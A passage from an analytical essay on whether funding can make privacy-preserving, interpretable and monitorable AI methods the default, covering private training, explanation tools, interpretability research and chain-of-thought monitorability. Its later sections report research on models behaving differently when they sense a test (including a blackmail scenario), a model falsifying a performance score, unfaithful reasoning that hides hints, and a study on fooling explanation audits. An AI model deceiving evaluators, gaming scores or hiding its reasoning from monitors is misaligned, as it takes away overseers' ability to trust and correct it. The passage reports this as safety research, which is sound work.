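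The protection had little effect on quality. In US English, people picked the private model's suggestions almost as often as those of its non-private predecessor. Google had first trained the private model on public web text, so it had less to learn from noisy updates. By a standard conversion, Zhang and colleagues' privacy figures give that model an ε of about 12 (with δ at 10⁻¹⁰). A later version performed as well with an ε of about 5.

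Google controlled the app, the training system and the servers, so it could make the private method standard through an internal rule, even without customer demand. The rule was also practical because the models were tiny: the larger ones had about 3 million parameters.

Developers of large language models have less reason to spread training over people's phones, because they get most of their text from the web, books and code, which they can collect in one place. The size of the models is also an obstacle. To help train a model with 70 billion parameters, a phone would need enough memory for the training and would have to transfer about 280 gigabytes in every round.

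In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines across three continents, so distance alone doesn't prevent shared training. But those machines had powerful GPUs, and the purpose was to pool computing power rather than to keep private data where it was stored. Even at Google, Zhang and colleagues expected secure hardware to play a larger role in features that use generative AI.

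### Private cloud services for AI

In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute for requests too demanding for the models on an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request and sends it only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has listed in a public log. Outside researchers can inspect that software. Apple designed the servers to delete each request after answering it. Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips for some Pixel phone features.

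Both companies paid for these services themselves, and their customers get the protection by default. Apple also has a commercial motive, since it advertises privacy as a reason to buy its phones. In January 2026 it announced that its future models would be based on Gemini and that its AI features would continue to run on its devices and Private Cloud Compute. Apple could change the source of its models and keep its privacy system because secure hardware does not affect model training.

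Secure hardware has become standard within these services but not for AI requests in general. Most chatbots run on servers whose operators can read the conversations. Providers use stored conversations to investigate misuse and, where a user's settings allow it, to train new models. They would have to give up much of this if they could no longer read the conversations. The extra computation secure hardware requires is probably not the main obstacle, since it amounts to only a few percent.

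### What decided adoption

Privacy-preserving methods became standard where one organisation had its own reason to want privacy and enough control to impose it. The Census Bureau had a legal duty, while Apple and Google controlled the phones and the software on them. Low cost also helped in keyboards and private cloud services. In web advertising, thousands of companies each had to decide whether to adopt the private tools, and most had no reason to. Research money helped develop ideas and train people, most clearly in the census, but it did not decide adoption in any of the five cases.

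The demand in premise 4 therefore doesn't have to come from a large market. A few powerful organisations may be enough, and a funder might be able to persuade them. But a default that they impose can end when their priorities change. None of the five cases passes the test of lock-in:

| Case | Is it the default for new projects? | Has the original support ended? | Is there a viable rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
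| DP-3T's approach to contact tracing | No, the main apps have closed | Largely, with the pandemic | Yes, but the phone makers put it at a disadvantage |
| Differential privacy in the census | No, the government banned it | Yes | Swapping was, until the same ban |
| Private federated learning in Gboard | Yes, under Google's 2023 rule | No, Google runs and pays for it | Yes, federated learning without added noise |
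| Privacy Sandbox | No | Yes, for most of the tools | Yes, cookies |
| Secure hardware for AI requests | Only in certain services | No, the companies still pay | Yes, ordinary servers |

Gboard comes closest to an example of lock-in, but its continued use of differential privacy can't show lock-in because Google's engineers have not been free to choose the less private method. The census may offer a better test. Under the 2026 order, Bureau employees can still use noise in their own journal articles and working papers if they add a disclaimer, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). If they keep choosing differential privacy for that work when nobody requires it, that would be some evidence that a method can stay in use after losing official support.

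## Interpretable methods: how they work, what they cost and what investment has bought

Interpretable methods, like privacy-preserving ones, vary enormously in how much accuracy they lose and how much extra computation they need. For predictions from tables of records, a model that fits on an index card can be about as accurate as a black box. For language models, one of the most readable designs so far needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model. Researchers can instead leave a model unchanged and try to explain it afterwards. This sacrifices almost no performance, but the explanation may be wrong.

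### Models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces a scoring table that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. A learning algorithm chose the table's questions and points.

| Question | Points if yes |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests? | 1 |
| At least five prior arrests? | 1 |
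| Any prior arrest under a local ordinance? | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release? | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release? | −1 |

The risk for a total score *s* is 1/(1 + *e*^(1 − *s*)). A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73 percent. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, which means a risk of 27 percent. A judge can check the sum, notice that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and decide how much that matters.

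The algorithms behind such models look for the one with the smallest value of

*error rate + λ × size of the model*

If λ, the penalty for each rule, is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce training error by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best model is computationally hard because there are so many candidates, but mathematical shortcuts help. One algorithm, CORELS, found the best short list of rules for a set of Florida arrest records in under a minute.

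Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income, she sees little difference in accuracy between simple and complicated methods. The three-rule list that CORELS found, based on age, sex and prior offences, was as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which also creates more chances for error. If clerks mistype each factor 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake.

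The comparison with COMPAS doesn't show whether complexity improves accuracy because, by Rudin's own account, COMPAS is not a machine learning model, and people could interpret it if its owner published it. The comparison shows only that secrecy didn't make COMPAS more accurate. Rudin's work on electrical failures in New York is more relevant. Results from different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, but researchers found faults in the data by reading the models, and correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly.

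*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, an independent study by Sven Kruschel and colleagues, compared interpretable and black-box models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Many of the interpretable models were additive, meaning they calculate a separate curve for each column and add up the results. An additive model with 40 curves is much harder to read than a five-line table, so some of the accuracy may require a less readable model.

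Rudin's claim is much weaker for images, sound and text, where a single pixel or letter means little. She thinks some interpretability is possible there without losing accuracy, but concedes that interpretability is harder to define for such data. Interpretable models also take more expert time to build.

A readable model doesn't always improve decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information.

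### Explanations added afterwards

LIME and SHAP are the best-known tools for explaining individual predictions of a black-box model. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The weights in the sum are the explanation, and they describe the model only near that input.

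SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. Suppose a bank's model estimates a 20 percent risk of default on average and 60 percent for one applicant. Its estimate for her would be 30 percent using only her income and 40 percent using only her debts. Adding income first raises the risk by 10 points, and debts then add 30. In the other order, each adds 20 points. SHAP averages over the two orders, so income gets 15 points and debts get 25, which add up to the 40-point difference from the average.

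With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually approximates. The method also needs a definition of "using only her income". A common one is to fill in the other facts from other applicants' records, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

LIME and SHAP explain a model's predictions by querying it with artificial records. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a classifier that discriminated by race on real records but used a harmless feature on artificial ones. The explanations often pointed to the harmless feature. A company could use the same trick to get a discriminatory model past an auditor.

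Explanations can mislead without any intent to deceive. Rudin argues that this happened when journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation can use race to match the predictions of a model that doesn't use it. A common explanation for image models is a saliency map, which is meant to highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the output. Rudin shows that one network's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look almost identical. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that some kinds of map hardly changed, so those maps can't be explaining what the network learned.

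An explanation can leave out parts of a model without being false. Rudin therefore overstates the problem when she argues that every explanation must be wrong somewhere because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. But users of LIME or SHAP often can't tell whether an explanation is accurate or misleading.

### Is this lock-in to the less reliable method?

After-the-fact explanation is now the usual way to make a black box more understandable, though interpretable models are a viable alternative for tabular data. It spread because the tools are free, work with almost any model and don't require a company to retrain it. Public research money partly funded two of these tools, LIME and SHAP. The LIME paper credits the Office of Naval Research, and the SHAP paper credits the National Science Foundation and the NIH. Companies adopted the results without being paid to, and Amazon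 and other cloud providers built such tools into their services.

There are some signs of lock-in. Rudin observed that universities trained researchers in deep learning but not in interpretable methods, and that standard toolkits offered little support for interpretable methods. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, says that most people using machine learning don't try to build an interpretable model. If so, they can't know whether one would be less accurate.

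Missing tools can't fully explain why black boxes remain common, because Microsoft has offered InterpretML, a free package that makes additive models about as easy to train as ordinary ones, since 2019. One reason is that a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but not for a rule that customers can copy onto a card. Rudin thinks only policy can overcome this obstacle, which would mean that research funding alone is not enough.

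Users may also need less from an explanation than Rudin demands. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people at organisations that used these tools and found that most explanations went to engineers who were debugging models, not to the people the decisions affected. A rough explanation can help an engineer find a fault, which the engineer can then check in other ways.

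Lock-in therefore explains the habit of starting with a black box more plausibly than it explains the use of tools such as SHAP. Once a bank has chosen a black box, SHAP is the easiest way to get reasons for the model's outputs. A funder who wanted to change the outcome would have to influence the initial choice of model, and better explanation tools might make that harder by making black boxes more acceptable.

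### Language models built to be interpretable

Developers can simplify a language model's internal connections, although nobody can write the model as a short list of rules. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. Each unit then connects to only a few others, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many units.

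The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could still do the task when every unit outside it was fixed at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

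The explanations also led to a successful prediction, which is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible description. One circuit computed how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

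Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. Part of the reason is Hooker's hardware lottery, which also affects pruned networks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that need dense grids are about 16 times as fast as the rest. But Gao and colleagues argue that even a specially designed chip could not make sparse models as efficient as ordinary ones, because it would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the strongest ordinary ones, and hope instead to build a series of interpretable models for study, up to about the level of GPT-3 from 2020.

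A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. This is further evidence that sparse models are interpretable, but it doesn't reduce the compute they need.

A less demanding kind of interpretability costs much less. Guide Labs, a company whose founders include Adebayo, built an 8-billion-parameter language model called Steerling-8B. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain, the company first used other language models to label its training text with about 33,000 concepts. Just before Steerling produces its output, an extra module splits its internal state into three parts:

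*state = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder*

The final step is a weighted sum, so each concept's contribution to each word can be calculated exactly. An operator can also change the output by weakening a concept, without retraining the model.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module across a thousandfold range of compute. The module made performance slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale. This is much more promising than private training, where the gap probably widens. The module also runs on ordinary GPUs and takes up only 4 percent of the model's parameters. If other laboratories confirm the result, even modest demand for this kind of interpretability might be enough to make it the default.

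So far the evidence comes from the developer, and the comparison with other companies' models is less impressive. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026), a summary of the work, reports that Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven tests, ahead of Meta's Llama 2 7B at 48.2 percent, which used about twice as much computation. But Guide Labs gave Steerling extra training on mathematics and code. On the five tests outside mathematics, Steerling averaged 61.8 percent, behind Llama 2, a 2023 model, at 64.0 percent.

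The module also explains only the last step. It shows which concepts raised the probability of a word, but the transformer that determines which concepts are active is still a black box. Some of the concepts are hard to recognise. When people read lists of words typical of a concept, they rated 55 percent of the lists as clearly forming a concept and 17 percent as incoherent. Guide Labs itself calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model".

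### Looking inside ordinary language models

Mechanistic interpretability need not change the model at all, so it need not reduce performance. The uncertainty is about how much researchers can learn from it. Individual units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, and for several years the most popular remedy was the sparse autoencoder. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activity of one layer as a list of numbers, *x*.
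2. Train a second network to convert *x* into a much longer list of features, *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero.
3. Have it rebuild *x* by adding up one fixed pattern for each active feature, in proportion to the feature's strength.
4. Adjust the second network to reduce the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features: *‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ × sum of f*.
5. Look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a name.

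Barez and colleagues write that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling up sparse autoencoders as one of its two main goals.

In 2025 the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether the autoencoders' features helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that differed from the training examples. The features did worse than linear probes, which are weighted sums of a layer's activity that researchers fit to labelled examples. Linear probes take almost no compute to train or run. Neel Nanda, who led the team, later explained that several other attempts at practical uses had also failed and that the few successes seemed contrived.

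Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covers a wider range of classification tasks, including ones with few examples or wrong labels. They had wanted the method to succeed, but in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they looked for a stronger baseline. The two studies share some authors, so they are not fully independent. Both studies also test sparse autoencoders on a task that suits probes, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for.

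Later work also casts doubt on that use. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. Real models may be easier or harder, but nobody can check because their true features are unknown. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether the extra network is necessary. They found that a model's ordinary units gave equally sparse descriptions, and that about 100 of them were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

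Sparse autoencoders are therefore a small example of a lead that did not last. They had ready-made collections such as Gemma Scope, free code and the attention of leading laboratories, but researchers could test a rival in a few weeks and had little to lose by switching. Google still extended Gemma Scope later that year, so it had not abandoned the method entirely.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which needs no second network. They calculated how a small change in a layer's activity would change the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a grid of numbers, *J*. To read a layer's activity *h*, they multiply it by *J* and apply the model's usual last step, which converts the result into a ranked list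 of words. The activity generally makes the model more likely to write these words, even if the model isn't about to write them.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, so the pattern must contribute to the answer.

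The lens has also exposed a weakness in ordinary safety tests. In a staged scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could resort to blackmail, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. The model never chose blackmail in this scenario, but it sometimes did after the researchers suppressed the patterns related to testing. It may therefore have avoided blackmail partly because it registered the situation as artificial.

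According to Anthropic, the patterns the lens finds account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The basic lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues report that readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Most of the published examples come from Anthropic's closed models, but the company released the code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

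### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme is the best-known publicly funded attempt to make AI interpretable. DARPA designed it in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help users understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues. Gunning's 2017 update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists questions that users should be able to answer, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?"

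Eleven teams in DARPA's programme worked on explaining image and video analysis or the decisions of autonomous systems. Some tried to make deep networks more explainable, others built interpretable models, and others approximated black-box models from the outside. Psychologists studied what makes an explanation useful. Funding several approaches was sensible, but Rudin objects to a chart in DARPA's call for proposals that showed, without any data, accuracy falling as methods became easier to explain. If researchers took the chart as fact, the programme may have strengthened the belief that interpretable models are less accurate, which discourages people from trying them.

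The teams tested their work on roughly 12,700 people, most of them online. Users generally preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of reading an explanation could worsen it. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. The difference between preference and performance matters for premise 4, because buyers who simply like explanations may be satisfied with unreliable ones.

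DARPA also planned for the work to outlast its funding. *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI* quotes the call, which said the final product would be a software library that defence or commercial developers could develop further. The library appeared in 2021, but it has had far fewer users than SHAP, which started earlier and was funded by ordinary grants. LIME was available even before the programme began. DARPA's programme trained researchers and produced useful evidence about explanations, but it did not establish a default tool.

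### What later investment has changed

Public support has continued on a smaller scale. In 2024 the National Science Foundation announced $9 million for a project at Northeastern University that lets researchers study the internals of large open models without owning the computers needed to run them. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness but did not set a budget.

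Companies now pay for much of the most visible interpretability research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have their own teams, and private investors have backed specialist companies such as Goodfire, which raised $150 million in February 2026. The largest developers already fund this work without public grants, so public money may be more useful for independent tests, such as trying to replicate the small performance loss reported for Steerling.

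In research, this investment has produced working tools, open collections of features and a community that can find its own mistakes, as the reversal on sparse autoencoders shows. Its effect on deployed systems is smaller but no longer negligible. In January 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their work had informed the use of probes to detect misuse in Gemini, Google's public chatbot. These probes build on the linear probe, which takes little compute and had outperformed sparse autoencoders. Anthropic describes a case from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model falsified a performance score while the lens showed the word "manipulation".

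Both uses help a developer monitor its own model. Neither gives people a reason when a model denies them a loan or parole, and neither requires anyone to choose an interpretable model. Users who want to know how a chatbot reached an answer usually have only its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering.

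## Written-out reasoning in language models as an unplanned default

Developers adopted chain of thought because it improved their language models' answers, so no funder had to promote it. The text also happened to be readable, which lets people follow some of a model's reasoning. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, calls this a "happy coincidence" in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. By late 2026 there were signs that the coincidence was ending.

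### Why models reason in text

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Suppose the stack has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. A problem with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, then takes at least ten passes. In a standard transformer, a result can get from the top of the stack back to the bottom only as a written token, so the model has to write down intermediate results.

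In 2022 Google researchers found that a large model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 18 to 57 percent when its prompt included a few worked solutions to imitate. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to write out their reasoning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dates the company's first convincing results to mid-2023. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model of this kind, in September 2024, and other leading developers soon followed.

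Text suited reinforcement learning because a model trained on human writing can already produce something like the steps a person would write down, which gives the training a good starting point. The model also picks each token partly at random, so its attempts differ and training can favour the better ones. Researchers had not planned on this. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a 2025 talk, Tomek Korbak recalled that ten years earlier researchers had expected AI agents to reason in long lists of numbers that nobody could read.

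### Why readable reasoning may not last

About 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that readable reasoning gives developers a new way to supervise AI systems. A person or a second model can check the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. These checks work best if developers reward only the result, because the model then has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look better than it is.

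The argument is strongest for hard problems, where the model needs the text as working memory. Korbak said in his talk that models also struggled to leave information out of their reasoning even when told to, which he gave as a second reason for confidence. But he was describing the models of 2025, and later training could change this behavior.

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile because training could reward reasoning for looking good, the text could drift away from ordinary English, or developers could adopt designs that reason in internal vectors, the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers. They asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing and why. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they also asked developers to publish the results and consider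 them when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer could do all this and still let the reasoning become less readable.

### How much the text reveals

In April 2025 Anthropic researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, and the models often made up a justification that left out the hint.

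The hint test's figures of 25 and 39 percent may understate how faithful the reasoning is. In July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Using a hint also takes little working memory, so the test is a poor guide to how faithful the reasoning is on hard problems.

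*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility, whether a reader can follow the text, from coverage, whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A model that does more of its reasoning internally may write clear English but leave out most of that reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning usually helps monitors. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read it did substantially better than those that saw only actions and answers. But the UK AI Security Institute found an exception in a simulation where one OpenAI model checked another's records for violations. The checker missed 19 percent of violations when it saw only actions and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation, so this result is a warning rather than a general estimate.

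### What keeps reasoning in text

Some of the benefits of written reasoning grow with use. Developers find faults by reading it, and models that work with search engines or run code must write text anyway. Developers can also use written reasoning to train models of any design. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written reasoning, to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Internal vectors are much harder to reuse because their meaning depends on the weights of the model that produced them.

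Readers' preferences matter too. When an early version of R1 mixed languages in its reasoning, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. It accepted slightly lower performance for the sake of readability, although the reward meant training the reasoning text directly. Readers have less influence over closed models, whose developers often show only a summary of the reasoning. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it, and secondarily to stop rivals from training on it.

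OpenAI also has a rule against supervising the reasoning during training. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reports a finding from March 2025 that supports this rule. OpenAI's researchers found that penalising a model for what it wrote in its reasoning made the reasoning less revealing. The rule has been hard to keep. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that automated graders accidentally saw the reasoning in some training runs for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models' reasoning harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis.

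### What moves reasoning out of text

Writing is a slow way for a model to store its work. Each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information. A vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers takes up 64,000 bits, though the model may not use all of them.

In 2024 researchers at Meta tested a method called Coconut, which feeds a model's last internal vector back in as its next input instead of converting it to a token. On one set of logic problems, a small model answered 97 percent correctly with Coconut and 78 percent with written reasoning. Coconut did worse than written reasoning on school mathematics, scoring 34 percent against 43 percent. It is also awkward to train because it has to compute its steps in order, like a recurrent network.

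A looped transformer avoids most of this problem. It runs some layers more than once before writing each token, so it can still process all the words of a training text at once. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as 200 layers while needing less memory. In the earlier example, the 1,000-step problem would need five passes instead of ten, and the model could write half as much. ByteDance reported in 2025 that a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, reports that some studies have found looped models can match standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power.

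OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. This appears to be the largest use of the technique so far, but the company has not published the full design. Pachocki says the longest chain of computation before each token is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would make Astra a modest step. Critics quoted by Kahn worry more that other companies may copy the technique and take it further.

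### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one kind of test, researchers changed a task, for example by adding a hint, and a monitor had to judge whether the change had influenced the model's answer. The score is the rate at which the monitor correctly answers yes multiplied by the rate at which it correctly answers no, so a monitor that always answers yes scores 0.

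Monitors that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra at most text lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out evidence the monitors needed. The gap narrowed when its reasoning was longer, but remained clear on two of the tests. Astra also had more control over the form of its reasoning, which makes that reasoning weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions such as using only lowercase letters 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

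Astra can also do much more without writing anything. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* compares its scores with those of GPT-5.5 when both models had to answer immediately:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles of the same kind) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
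| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The same analysis estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that would probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate for Astra is rough because it had nearly perfect scores on ten of the tests. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without these, the estimate was 2.5 hours. The scores in the table don't depend on that assumption, and they show a large improvement.

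OpenAI is quite confident that design changes such as looping did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some design changes do improve what models can do without written reasoning, as does better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up, although they used indirect measures of monitorability. If they are right, written reasoning will become less informative as models improve, even if every developer avoids looping.

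OpenAI still says that preserving monitorability is a core research goal, and that it will not accept a decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models behave well. It did not specify the limit when it released Astra. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did worse again on some monitoring tests, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Lock-in, coincidence or norm?

Written reasoning meets the first condition of the lock-in test because it is the default in new leading models. The second condition is that the default has outlasted its original support. Written reasoning spread because of its performance, not because anyone subsidised readability, and its performance still supports it.

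The third condition is a viable rival. No public evidence shows that a model reasoning entirely in internal vectors can match the best models that write out their reasoning, so text may be the better method for hard problems. OpenAI adopted looping, which competes with part of the written reasoning, despite having years of experience and software built around text. OpenAI can write its own tools, so its choice mostly reflects performance and cost. Smaller developers may find it harder to change because they depend on shared software and on reasoning that other models have written. But the companies that set the direction of the field show little sign of lock-in.

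A coincidence of interests explains the history better. Developers wanted better answers, safety researchers wanted readable reasoning, and for a few years the same technique provided both. The two goals have begun to diverge. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger one reasoning briefly and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. The paper calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". A company can save money by letting its models write less, without deciding to abandon written reasoning.

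Some researchers are trying to turn this unplanned default into a norm. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and, separately, Mikita Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted proposals for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had been pressing for an industry-wide commitment. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. It also said it agreed that preserving monitorability requires such a commitment.

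Developers need a joint commitment because a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable pays the extra cost alone, while its competitors can offer cheaper or more capable models. Farmers faced a similar problem with insecticides. OpenAI has released some of its monitorability tests so that other developers can report comparable results, and TNW reports that signatories of the EU's code of practice must give regulators their evaluations of new models. These measures make a decline in monitorability easier to notice, but they don't require anyone to stop it.

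## Whether a default would last once the funding stops

Economists who study clean energy work on a version of the problem in premise 5, which is whether a few years of government funding can lead people to keep choosing a cleaner technology after the funding stops.

### A model in which researchers follow profits

In Arthur's model, adopters follow earlier adopters. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled another reason why a lead might last, which is that researchers follow profits. Their economy makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable and fossil energy. In each period, scientists choose which of the two to work on. A successful scientist improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage and earns the profit from it for one period. Scientists therefore compare

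*profit from clean research / profit from dirty research = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1 − α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)*

The first term compares the chances of success. The second compares the prices of the two inputs, and α measures how much production relies on machines. The third compares market sizes, meaning the number of workers who use each kind of machine. The last compares how good past research has made each kind of machine.

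The price term pulls research toward the technology that is behind, because its output is scarcer and more expensive. Market size and past progress usually pull research toward the leader. The net effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 3, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of dirty energy cuts its use relative to clean energy by about 3 percent. Research goes to the leader when ε is above 1, meaning the inputs are substitutes, and to whichever technology is behind when ε is below 1, meaning they are complements.

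If the chances of success are equal and each period's progress is small, the ratio reduces to roughly (A_c/A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)). Suppose α is one third, ε is 3, and clean machines are half as good as dirty ones. Clean research then earns about 40 percent as much as dirty research, so a government would have to add about 150 percent to the profits of clean research to make scientists switch. If clean machines improve by 10 percent a year while dirty ones do not improve, they catch up in eight years, after which the subsidy can end and the scientists will stay in clean research.

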